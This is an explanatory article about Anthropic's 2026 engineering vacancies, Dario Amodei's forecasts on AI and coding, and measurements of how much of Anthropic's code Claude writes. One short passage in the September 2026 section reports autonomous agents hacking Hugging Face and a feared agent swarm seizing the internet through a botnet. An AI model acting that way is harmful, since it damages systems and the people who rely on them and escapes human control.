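# Anthropic's engineering job listings and Dario Amodei's predictions about AI and coding

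## What was reported about Anthropic's hiring in April 2026?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce computer code. Dario Amodei is a co-founder of the company and its chief executive. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* that the company first sold shares to the public in late 2026, making hundreds of people millionaires.

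Quartz's *Anthropic's AI products are destabilizing software, reshaping how engineers work* described software engineers in March 2026 as among the customers Anthropic has tried hardest to win. Anthropic's product for them is Claude Code, which began as an internal tool and was released in early 2025. Claude Code is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and uses tools such as a code editor. A programmer describes a change in ordinary English, and Claude Code finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and tries again if something breaks.

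In mid-April 2026 several news outlets, most of them Indian, contrasted Amodei's forecasts that AI would soon write nearly all code with Anthropic's job listings. The company's careers page advertised more than 400 engineering jobs, some with salaries above $400,000. Most of the coverage treated this as a contradiction, or at least an embarrassment. Whether the two conflict depends on a distinction that many of the headlines left out.

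### Coding and software engineering

Coding is writing the text of a program. Software engineering also includes specifying what the program should do, designing it, reviewing and testing the code, securing it and keeping it running. Suppose a bank wants to let customers freeze a lost card from their phones. Somebody has to decide whether a frozen card still pays for subscriptions, how the feature fits with the fraud department's software, and what happens if a thief has both the card and the phone. Most of those decisions come before the coding, and somebody has to test the feature afterward.

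Amodei draws the same line. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that people had repeatedly misread his forecasts. A world in which AI writes 90% of the lines of code and a world that needs 90% fewer software engineers were, he said, "worlds apart". Between the two he placed the rest of an engineer's work, such as setting up the computers on which a program will run, testing features and writing memos. (He does expect AI to get through that work as well, and quickly.)

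In an interview, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, regarded coding as solved and named three remaining tasks: directing agents, understanding users and deciding what to build. LeadDev's *Claude Code creator says developers will become builders. Do they agree?* (2026) discussed the interview in May. Some developers objected to the headline's word "builders" because they thought it stripped engineering of its complexity. People in the trade therefore agree that some work will remain, but disagree about how much and how hard it will be.

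### The April counts

The most widely repeated figure came from Ankita Garg of India Today, who found about 429 open engineering roles on Anthropic's official careers site. JL reposted the article in *Anthropic Says Software Engineers Will Be Obsolete*. It named research engineers, full-stack software engineers (who work on both what users see and the systems behind it), performance engineers (who make software run faster or on less hardware) and engineering managers.

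Other versions of the story gave different numbers. TelecomLive's *Anthropic CEO said 'coding is going away', now it's hiring 434 engineers* has 434 in its headline but "approximately 454" in its text. Careers pages change daily, which could account for a difference of five or even twenty-five. It is also unclear which jobs to count. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, told applicants in March that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering, so a reporter who includes the research jobs will get a much larger total than one who doesn't.

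In mid-May, the job board Zero G Talent listed 404 openings at Anthropic across all departments, including sales and finance, which is fewer than Garg had found in engineering alone a month before. The board may have missed some listings, or Garg's total may have included jobs that other people would not call engineering. "More than 400" is a fair summary of what reporters found in April, but the exact number is uncertain.

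The coverage was more misleading about salaries. Garg wrote that there were "several high-value roles" paying between $320,000 and $405,000. Not all 429 jobs paid that much, though readers could easily get that impression from the coverage. Zero G Talent's list included an IT support engineer in San Francisco at $170,000 to $230,000 and an infrastructure engineer at $300,000 to $405,000.

Anthropic also advertised salaries above $405,000. Its January 2026 listing for an engineer on Claude Code gave a base salary of $320,000 to $560,000 a year, with company shares and benefits on top. TelecomLive called $405,000 the top of the "pay packages" on offer, which confuses base salary with total pay. JL's headline gave the pay as "over $500K", a figure that appears nowhere in the article but happens to be closer to the top of Anthropic's range than the article's own figure.

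### "Coding is going away"

Most of these stories relied on a quotation from a podcast that Amodei recorded in February 2026 with Nikhil Kamath, co-founder of the Indian brokerage Zerodha. Kamath, whose listeners are mostly young Indians who hope to start companies, asked what a 20- or 25-year-old should study. Amodei recommended work that involves relating to people, and said that code and software engineering were increasingly becoming work for AI. Kamath asked whether he meant coding or engineering.

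In The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei replied that "coding is going away first", then rephrased this to say that AI models were taking over coding before the rest. He said the broader task of software engineering would take longer, though he expected AI to do that end to end as well. Even then, he said, people might still handle design, understanding what users want, and managing teams of AI models.

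That answer gave an order, which some reports soon dropped. NDTV kept it, reporting that coding would go first and that software engineering would feel the effects in the long run. Inshorts' *Anthropic CEO shares career advice for Indian students*, a summary a few lines long, cut the quotation to "coding is going away", without the "first", although it did include the list of things that might remain. By April, the TelecomLive item had Amodei saying that coding is going away "and so is all of software engineering". He had said that he expected both, but without the order, Anthropic's hundreds of engineering vacancies seem to contradict him, when they are roughly what one would expect in the first stage.

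Garg's article was more careful here than most. It quoted the word "first" and explained that Amodei was separating writing code from an engineer's wider responsibilities. It was less careful about dates. It presented his forecast that AI would write 90% of code soon and essentially all of it within 12 months as current, and placed it among conversations held "this year". Amodei made that forecast in March 2025, so the 12 months had just run out when India Today published the article. Garg's version was also more certain, saying that AI "will" write essentially all the code, whereas Outlook Business' *Are Silicon Valley Techbros Overhyping the AI Job Threat?*, printed in June 2026, quotes Amodei as saying "we may be in a world where" it does.

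Much of this coverage was Indian, probably for two reasons. Amodei had been in Bengaluru in February for a company event, and Anthropic had opened an office there, its second in Asia after Tokyo, with plans to hire local people for a wide range of jobs. India also has a very large number of software engineers and engineering students, and whether coding is going away affects their plans for the next year.

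### The explanation that came with the story

The headline of Garg's article presented a contradiction that the article itself partly resolved. Garg attributed it partly to timing, writing that AI had reduced the need for repetitive coding but could not yet replace engineers altogether, and that building better AI systems takes deep technical expertise. The article called this a moment of "overlap" between the old way of working and the new one.

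It also quoted Amodei on what programmers still had to do: set the conditions a program must meet, decide on the overall design, make new code work with other people's code, and judge whether the design is secure. Humans would keep doing these things as long as AI was bad at them. Garg added that nobody could say what would happen if AI learned to do them too. The headline left out this distinction between coding and engineering, which explains most of the apparent conflict between Amodei's predictions and Anthropic's hiring.

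The article's other suggestion was that new jobs would appear. Amodei's example was the forward deployed engineer, a technical worker who works closely with a customer to adapt an AI system to the customer's needs. He offered it as one possible case in which "one thing goes away and another door opens". AI companies do advertise for this job. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) took such advertisements as a hint of how difficult it is to get AI working inside other companies. One job title cannot account for 429 vacancies, though, and Garg did not say how many were for forward deployed engineers.

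### Where the comparison came from

Two months before India Today's report, a user of X asked Cherny why Anthropic needed engineers at all if Claude was generating most of its code. In a reply that Willison (2026) quoted on 14 February, Cherny said that someone has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next, and that "great engineers are more important than ever".

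ITPro's *Claude Code creator Boris Cherny says software engineers are 'more important than ever'* reported the exchange and checked it against the careers page. It found 24 open roles in product engineering and design and 26 for software engineers in infrastructure. Garg's count of 429 in April was more than eight times ITPro's total of 50 in February. It is more likely that ITPro counted two categories of job and Garg counted everything that looked like engineering than that Anthropic's vacancies grew that much in two months.

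When another user pressed the point, Cherny said Amodei was talking about "what's next" rather than the current state of the profession. Ten days after Willison posted the first reply, Munis (2026), in *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'*, reported Cherny's own view that the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of the year. Cherny's published comments therefore already contained both halves of the April story by late February.

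The compiler of GrepJob, a site that tracks job advertisements, seems to have been the first person to chart Anthropic's monthly software engineering vacancies against the dates of its leaders' statements about AI and coding. The compiler announced the result on the forum Hacker News on 26 February, posting as kylem866, in *Anthropic is hiring more SWEs than ever, despite AI replacement claims* (SWE is short for software engineer). A new quotation from Anthropic about the end of software engineers seemed to go viral every month, and kylem866 wanted to see whether the company was hiring fewer of them. Vacancies had risen by 170% since January 2025, and the rise was getting steeper. To explain the mismatch, kylem866 suggested that AI companies gain by claiming their products will automate jobs because customers and investors want to hear it.

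One of the first replies on the forum disputed the conclusion but not the numbers. Its writer had started coding eight months earlier with no experience and had since released a working application with AI's help, but still made the design decisions and fixed the failures at two in the morning. The writer thought AI was changing what a developer is and might well increase demand for experienced engineers to guide and review newcomers' work.

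In March, Quartz cited the 170% figure, which it credited to "one tracker", as a sign that Anthropic's hiring was more complicated than its executives suggested. AI Productivity's *Anthropic's SWE Hiring Up 188%* used a different figure from the same tracker and advised programmers worried about their jobs to watch hiring budgets and ignore what chief executives say on podcasts.

Later in March the comparison reached a larger audience on X through Rohan Paul, who comments on AI there. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Predicts Coding Jobs Gone in a Year* (2026), a gentic.news article, describes his post, but the article is AI-generated, so its details need some caution. According to the article, Paul wrote that Amodei expected coding jobs to disappear within a year while Anthropic was hiring dozens of engineers, because someone still has to make sure that AI-written code does not break once customers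 are using it. This version again changed Amodei's forecast, which had been about the task of coding rather than jobs.

India Today's main contribution in April was the count of 429 vacancies, which fits in a headline more easily than "up 170%", a figure that needs a chart and a starting date to mean anything. By June, Outlook Business had used the count to support a claim that Garg had not used it for, that most of Amodei's forecasts about AI and code had failed to come true. The count is poor evidence for that claim, since a company could have AI write all of its code and still want several hundred more engineers for the rest of the job.

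## What exactly did Dario Amodei predict, and by when?

The forecast in the April stories, that AI would soon write 90% of code, is one of several Amodei made between March 2025 and September 2026. Some are about writing code, others about an engineer's whole job, and others about how many people will have jobs at all. Much of the coverage treated them as a single prediction.

### Code, engineering work and jobs

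In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei described a spectrum of AI coding milestones. At the near end, AI writes 90% of the lines of code, and a little further on it writes 100%, which he considered a big step up in productivity. Next, AI does 90% of an engineer's tasks from beginning to end, and later all the tasks that make up the job today. Engineers could still have work then, by moving up to manage what the AI does. The last milestone is a 90% drop in demand for software engineers, which he thinks will also happen.

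The 90% figure therefore appears in three places with three meanings. If an engineer spends two days of a five-day week coding, an AI that writes 90% of the code takes over at most 36% of the engineer's week, and less if somebody has to read what it wrote. The effect on the number of engineers also depends on how much more software people want once each piece takes less work.

Patel also argued that the share of lines AI writes is a poor measure of how much more productive engineers have become. Compilers, which turn a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, could already be said to write all the lines of software. Amodei agreed, and called 90% of the lines "a very weak criterion".

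### March 2025: the share of code

Amodei made the 90% forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy institute. Its president, Michael Froman, asked whether AI would let people do far more or leave everyone on the sofa living on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every citizen. Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two, and used programming as his example because it was one of the areas where AI was progressing fastest.

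Amodei made two forecasts in consecutive sentences, according to CFR's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" about AI writing 90% of the code. He was less sure that AI would be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, saying only that "we may be" in that world.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He began with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience, but nothing else in the sentence limits the claim to Anthropic, and a listener could reasonably have taken it to cover the whole software industry. Eleven months later he told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", naming Anthropic and many users of its models. That is an easier test than the original wording suggests, and whether even Anthropic met it depends on which code is counted.

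The rest of his answer at CFR got much less attention, although India Today quoted his list of what programmers would still have to do, from specifying a program to judging its security. Amodei expected human productivity to rise as long as AI was bad at some of these tasks. But eventually AI would take over "all those little islands" too, and he expected the same in every industry. He would rather this happened to everyone than to a random half of the workforce. He thought the second outcome would be the most divisive, because society would in effect be telling those people that they were useless.

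He did not say when the islands would disappear. Earlier in the same conversation, however, he had said that in two, three or maybe four years AI would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. An AI like that would leave few islands in software engineering. Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident and that progress might stop within months.

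### May 2025: the number of jobs

Amodei made his best-known forecast about employment two months later, in an interview with the news outlet Axios, published in its *Behind the Curtain* column under the headline "A white-collar bloodbath". He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in the next one to five years. The forecast covered jobs in technology, finance, law, consulting and other office professions, not just software engineering.

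Axios paraphrased those figures, so it is hard to know how Amodei hedged them. It quoted him on a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios presented that as one very possible future. This warning was much more definite than the one at CFR, where he had given no figure for unemployment.

The column also said Amodei and others feared that businesses would first stop opening new jobs or filling the ones people left, and would then replace their remaining workers with agents. If that happened, a fall in vacancies would be among the earliest signs, so a count of job listings is more relevant to this forecast than to the one about code. But the count would have to cover entry-level jobs across the whole economy. Several hundred vacancies at one fast-growing company, many of them for experienced engineers, are weak evidence either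 way.

### January and February 2026: the engineer's whole job

Amodei made the claim about engineering work at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, where Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed him alongside Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. She asked Amodei whether he still expected a model to match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. He said he didn't think that prediction would turn out to be far off, because models good at coding and AI research would help build the next models and so speed up development. He added that some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model produced.

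Amodei then made the prediction that people repeated. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, which speech recognition software produced, he said "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from a model that does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end. This is a much larger claim than his prediction about 90% of the code, with a similarly short deadline, but he hedged it much more heavily. He added that AI cannot speed up every part of the process, since chips take time to make and models take time to train. He said he could easily see how the full loop might take a few years, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

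Minton Beddoes also asked about the jobs forecast, pointing out that economists had so far found no discernible effect of AI on employment. Amodei said he had never claimed that the effect was already there, and he stuck by one to five years from when he first gave the figure. He said the jobs forecast had a later deadline than the technology forecast because, although AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, employers take time to replace workers, and workers can move to other jobs. Most people once farmed, and their descendants found jobs in factories and then in offices. He worried that this time the change would come too fast for people to adapt.

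In the same answer, Amodei said he could foresee a time when Anthropic would need fewer people at the junior level and then at the intermediate level, and that the company was already thinking about how to handle that sensibly. This prediction is more relevant to the April stories than anything he said at CFR. He gave no date and did not include senior engineers.

Within days he published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a long essay on the dangers of AI. He defined "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including programming, and can work alone for days or weeks. He wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further, and that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

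A few weeks after Davos, Amodei gave Patel a longer deadline for what sounds like nearly the same achievement. He was very confident about tasks where a computer can check the result, and thought AI would be able to do "end-to-end coding" in one or two years. He thought it could not possibly take ten. The two statements are compatible if six to twelve months was the earliest he thought likely and one to two years was the forecast he was confident in. If the Davos forecast has failed by January 2027, the more confident one will still have a year left.

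In the podcast with Nikhil Kamath, which The Singju Post dates to 24 February, Amodei said coding would come first and the rest of software engineering later, but he gave no deadline for either. He also said that a person who does the last 5% of a task becomes 20 times more productive, but that at some point AI reaches 99%, "and then it becomes harder".

### May and June 2026: a change of emphasis

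On 5 May 2026, Amodei shared a stage with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic press briefing on financial services in New York. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%, which grows to become all of their work and makes them about ten times as productive. He also cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource, originally coal, when machines use it more efficiently.

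Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported this as a change in Amodei's story and offered two explanations: either new evidence had persuaded him, or his earlier warnings had become too damaging for a company that was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and faced uncertain regulation. Both explanations assume the idea was new to him, but he had already said at CFR, in the same passage as the 90% forecast, that people would become more productive as long as some pieces of the job remained for them. In May he changed only how much time he gave to the hopeful half of the argument.

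He still warned the same audience that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that putting that much strain on an economy might cause a "big disruption". He said companies could use AI to do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people, and that the second option took creativity.

In an interview published on 16 May, eleven days after the New York event, Amodei warned of fast economic growth combined with high unemployment. According to *Anthropic CEO警告* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the interview took place in January. Someone going by publication dates would wrongly think that he had turned hopeful and then gloomy again within two weeks.

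In June he returned to the darker theme in a new essay on government policy, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By then he described AI as writing "most of the code at major AI companies", a claim about the present that is more modest than "essentially all". Business Today (2026) quoted him as saying that "significant enduring job loss" was possible and "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI copies human thinking so broadly. The same article then omitted the "may", stating that he believes job losses are not temporary. Anthropic was at least as cautious that month in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), accepting that some displacement may be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much".

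Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as writing that he had warned about jobs to give governments and companies the best chance to adapt, not because he was trying to be a "prophet of doom". The remedies in his essay were also conditional. He wanted better data on displacement and incentives for employers to keep workers, and he suggested universal basic income if AI reduced the demand for labor more permanently.

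In July, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, described a warning from Amodei in May 2025, a stronger one in January 2026, some moderation in May and a fresh escalation in June. That fairly describes the tone, but the forecasts also became less specific. In May 2025 Amodei gave a percentage and a range of years, and he defended the range in January 2026. The press quotations from his May and June 2026 statements describe how jobs might change or disappear, but give no figure for how many and no date.

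### September 2026: another "6–12 months"

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published a post that, like his Davos forecast, contained a deadline of 6 to 12 months, but this one concerned security. Hundreds of autonomous agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* that Amodei worried a more capable swarm could, within that time, take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

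In his September post, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to improve itself. He used this to argue that the industry should slow down. At Davos in January, he had described the same loop to explain how a model might match Nobel laureates by about 2026 or 2027.

### What his colleagues predicted

Other people at Anthropic have made similar forecasts, some of them bolder. Adam Wolff, an engineer there, wrote on X in November 2025 that software engineering might be "done" as early as the first half of 2026. Boris Cherny's forecast about the job title was a little weaker than most retellings suggest. Fortune (2026) quoted him in February as saying on Lenny's Podcast that by the end of the year the title would "start to go away" and that "builder" would replace it. This is a forecast about what people do and what they are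 called, since a company can rename its engineers without employing fewer of them.

In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he didn't expect AI to have made unemployment noticeably higher a year later. Lichtenberg contrasted this with Amodei's warnings. McCrory's outlook is certainly much calmer, but the two predictions could both be right. Amodei's range runs to May 2030, so if McCrory is right, the rise in unemployment would have to come in the nearly three years after his forecast ends.

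### When the deadlines fall

The table converts Amodei's forecasts about work into calendar dates, counting from the month in which he made each one.

| Made in | Forecast | Kind of claim | How sure he was | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Share of code | "I think we'll be there" | June to September 2025 |
| March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | Share of code | "We may be" | March 2026 |
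| March 2025 | AI can do anything a person does on a computer | Share of all computer work | 70 to 80% | March 2027 to March 2029 |
| May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs go; unemployment reaches 10 to 20% | Number of jobs | "Could", in Axios' paraphrase | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| January 2026 | AI does most or all of software engineers' work | Share of engineering work | "I don't know, we might be" | July 2026 to January 2027 |
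| February 2026 | AI can do end-to-end coding | Share of engineering work | Very confident | February 2027 to February 2028 |
| February 2026 | Demand for software engineers falls by 90% | Number of jobs | "I think will happen" | None |

The deadline for the 90% prediction passed in September 2025, seven months before the April stories described it as still to come. The twelve-month deadline passed in March 2026, so by mid-April a reporter could have asked Anthropic whether AI was writing nearly all the code. In early December 2026, the Davos deadline was still about six weeks away.

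The deadline for essentially all code is somewhat ambiguous. At CFR Amodei said "and then in twelve months", which most naturally means twelve months from that evening, but could mean twelve months after AI had reached 90%. On the second reading, the deadline would fall between June and September 2026. Amodei has also misdated the 90% forecast. He told Patel in February 2026 that he had made it "about eight or nine months ago", when it was eleven, and counting from his recollection would move that forecast's deadline to the end of 2025.

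Hundreds of engineering vacancies would most directly contradict the last forecast in the table, since a company that needs 90% fewer engineers has little reason to advertise for more. Amodei has never said when he expects that forecast to come true.

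## Does AI now write 90% of Anthropic's code?

AI was probably writing 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2026, but probably not a year earlier, at the deadline for Amodei's forecast. Both answers depend on which code one counts, and people at Anthropic have often given a percentage without explaining what it was a percentage of.

### Ways to count code

AI's share of code is usually the percentage of lines of merged code that AI wrote. Merged code is code that a company has accepted into a shared code base. A company can measure this share fairly easily because the code base has a history of every change, but it needs a rule for counting lines that Claude drafted and an engineer then edited.

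Counting commits instead of lines can give a very different answer. A commit is one recorded set of changes, of any size. If Claude makes one commit of 900 lines and an engineer makes nine commits of ten lines each, Claude has written 91% of the lines but made 10% of the commits.

Some counts also include code that nobody merges. Engineers and researchers write a lot of short scripts, such as ones to rename files or graph experimental results, and throw them away after one run. These scripts are easy to hand over to AI, so including them raises AI's share. No complete record of them exists, so any figure that includes them is partly guesswork.

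Whether Amodei was right also depends on whose code is counted. If he meant the whole industry, he was wrong by a wide margin. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, collected figures from other companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had put AI's share there at about 30% in April 2025, and Salesforce had given a similar number. Researchers writing in the journal Science found that AI wrote about 29% of American Python functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Nadella's figure is too early to test the forecast, but Nolan was writing four months after the deadline and still described the shares outside the leading AI companies as much lower.

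Industry-wide output is also hard to count. Amplifying's *Claude Code*, a page in an index of 35 coding agents, attributes 12.5 million commits and pull requests (proposed changes) on public GitHub to Claude Code by 9 June 2026. That figure is a minimum because it excludes work that carries no sign of which agent did it. Some estimates of this kind shift by 30% to 40% between measurements.

### The Dreamforce claim

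In September 2025, six months after the forecast, Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He complained that people thought he had been proved wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". That would be a bad reason to reject a forecast about code, but a share of 70% would be a good reason, because he had predicted 90%.

He went further in October, in a conversation with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at the company's Dreamforce conference. Amodei said that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with, "that is absolutely true". Benioff asked whether AI was now writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic. "On many teams," Amodei replied, "not uniformly".

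The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) omitted the qualification about "many" teams and gave the figure as approximately 90% of the code used within the company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* mentioned teams in its text but changed "many" to "most".

Later that month, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, examined the exchange in detail in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The post charitably took Amodei's forecast to be about Anthropic alone, and still concluded that it had not come true. It estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, and about 50% across the company. If all useful code was counted, including scripts run only once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but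 Redwood Research doubted that most people had understood Amodei to mean that.

These estimates are compatible with what Amodei told Benioff about "many teams". Suppose Anthropic had ten teams that merged equal amounts of code, and AI wrote 90% of it on three of them and 33% on the other seven. AI would then have written about 50% of the company's merged code.

Redwood Research was also much more explicit than Amodei about what code to count. It included the kinds of code that employees write or might plausibly have written, mostly as recorded in merged changes. It excluded code that models produce during their own training and material that they generate in bulk to train other models. It also counted any amount of extra code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as employees sometimes write that kind of code. This last rule makes the forecast easier to meet, since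 every extra line AI writes raises its share.

The post's 50% estimate is better defined than supported. The post drew on Amodei's public remarks, private discussions with Anthropic staff, and an Anthropic employee's claim at a conference called The Curve that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, which the post rejected as "straightforwardly false". None of these is a measurement, and readers can't check the private discussions. But the estimate is consistent with figures Anthropic published the following June, which put Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. Linear interpolation between those points gives about 45% for October 2025, though the share may not have grown linearly.

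Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's forecast of "three to six months" to mean that AI would most likely reach 90% after four and a half months, with about a 65% chance of doing so within six. Redwood's own estimate was 9 to 15 months, or between December 2025 and June 2026, which would make Amodei too optimistic by months rather than years.

The post criticized Amodei's remarks at Dreamforce more than the forecast itself. He had called the prediction true, backed off when Benioff pressed him, and never clearly corrected the record, so the post didn't blame journalists for reporting the confident version. It noted that he had an incentive to make his prediction look right and AI progress look fast, and advised readers not to rely much on his off-the-cuff numbers. It asked Anthropic to publish the share of its code that AI writes, and to explain the measurement, in something like a system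 card, the formal report that an AI company issues with a new model.

The criticism seems fair, because Amodei runs the company and could have asked for the real figure the next day and published it. He did qualify his claim almost at once, and the post acknowledged that anyone who followed the whole exchange carefully could have come away with roughly the right idea.

### Two ways to reach 90%

Redwood Research also doubted that 90% would mean much even if Anthropic reached it. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive at that point, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of little value. Amodei had said at Dreamforce that teams were roughly ten times as productive, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

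An example shows how people can disagree so widely about the same percentage. Suppose an engineer normally writes 1,000 lines of code a week, and AI now writes 900 of them. The software is the same as before, and the engineer saves the time those 900 lines used to take, minus the time spent checking them.

Now suppose instead that the engineer still writes all 1,000 lines, and AI adds another 9,000 for dashboards and options that nobody uses. AI has again written 90% of the code, but the engineer has saved no time and may have lost some reading the extra code.

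Lines of code per engineer is an even worse guide here. An engineer who has gained most of a week's typing time still produces 1,000 lines, while one who has gained nothing produces ten times as many as before.

One reader of the post objected that engineers at a good company remain responsible for the quality of what they submit, so a gain of less than double would mean that the quality of merged code at Anthropic had dropped sharply. The reader would have been surprised by anything below a fourfold gain at a share of 90%. Few engineers would knowingly merge 9,000 useless lines, but code can work well and still be worth little. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were fixes for minor annoyances, which employees said they would normally have put off. Those fixes have some value, but presumably less than the work employees used to do first.

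### From "pretty much 100%" to "more than 80%"

In January 2026 Boris Cherny wrote on X that he had not written any code by hand for more than two months. He said he had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. He put the share of code written by Claude across the rest of Anthropic at "pretty much 100%".

When Nolan reported this, an Anthropic spokesperson gave lower figures of between 70% and 90% for the company and about 90% for Claude Code's own code. Cherny knew his own habits, but he runs the team that makes the tool and is unlikely to be a typical user, so the spokesperson's range is the safer guide to the company. It isn't very informative, though, because Amodei had given the same range in September. Either Claude's share had barely changed in four months or, more likely, the range was too wide to show a change.

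Tech Newsday used another version of the claim in its headline, *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*. "The code behind Claude" could mean the programs that train the model, the app that customers use, or all of the company's code. The article's supporting quotation was the one from Dreamforce.

In June 2026, Anthropic finally explained what it was counting. *When AI builds itself*, a paper by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May. According to a footnote, the public estimates of 90% or more by Anthropic's leaders included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged to production, meaning the software in use.

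Eight months after Dreamforce, Anthropic's own measurement of Claude's share of merged code was still above 80%, and the company did not claim that it had reached 90%. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* used the leaders' estimate in its headline and explained the difference between that estimate and the measurement in its text.

Anthropic argued that its measured figure was, if anything, too low. Its attribution system misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and the lines it does not credit to Claude include some that ordinary software generated automatically. For example, if Claude wrote 82 of 100 merged lines, ordinary software generated 10 and people typed 8, Claude's share would be 82% of all the lines but 91% of those written by Claude or people. Anthropic did not publish the real breakdown, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with actual figures.

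### Eight times as much code

The June paper also claimed that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as before, and this claim got at least as much attention. The paper's introduction compares code per quarter with 2021 to 2025, while the main text compares code per day in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Fortune gave the baseline as "before 2025". The comparison with 2024 is more precise. The baseline matters a little because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and then started to climb, so including 2025 raises the baseline and makes the multiple smaller.

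Later in June Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, repeated the figure on a podcast. According to Richmond (2026), in *Anthropic Technical Expert*, she also said that designers and product managers on her team now check in code. If Anthropic adds their code to the total but divides by the number of engineers, part of the rise comes from having more people contribute. (The label on Anthropic's chart is "per person", which suggests that it may not have made this mistake.)

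The eightfold rise and the 80% share together imply that most of Claude's code is additional. For every 1,000 lines an engineer merged in 2024, they now merge 8,000, and Claude writes at least 6,400 of them. Even if Claude had taken over all of the original 1,000 lines, the other 5,400 would be additional. In quantity, Anthropic is closer to the engineer with 9,000 extra lines than to the one who handed over 900. How much it has gained depends mainly on the value of the additional code.

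Some of this code is clearly useful. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in the company's API, the service through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years, which means that in practice nobody would have done it.

To estimate the overall gain, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because other research had found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. It called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

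### The position in late 2026

The number of code changes rose much faster over the summer. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, quoted the company as saying it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure looks more like a peak than an average, because the accompanying chart reaches 30,401 on 9 September after about 17,000 a day earlier that month. The figures also count changes rather than lines. Anthropic moved to a new code review system between late May and mid-July, and if its engineers or their agents now split their work into smaller changes, the count would rise without any more code.

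The latest figure comes from Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator before its initial public offering. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French report on the original filing, put the 90% in its headline in late October. Anthropic later amended the filing. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial site, reports Anthropic's disclosure that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code base in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as the average for 2024.

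The Chinese item carries a notice that AI generated it, so its details need some care. The jump from 8 times to 45 times in a single quarter is large but believable, because merged changes rose from about 3,000 a day in late May to 17,000 in early September. It is less clear what counts as a "contribution". The September figure is comparable with May's figure of over 80% if a contribution is a line of merged code, but not if it is a change of any size. Still, the September figure is the best evidence so far that the share has passed 90%. Investors can sue over false statements, so a company has to be more careful in a filing to a regulator than its chief executive does on a conference stage.

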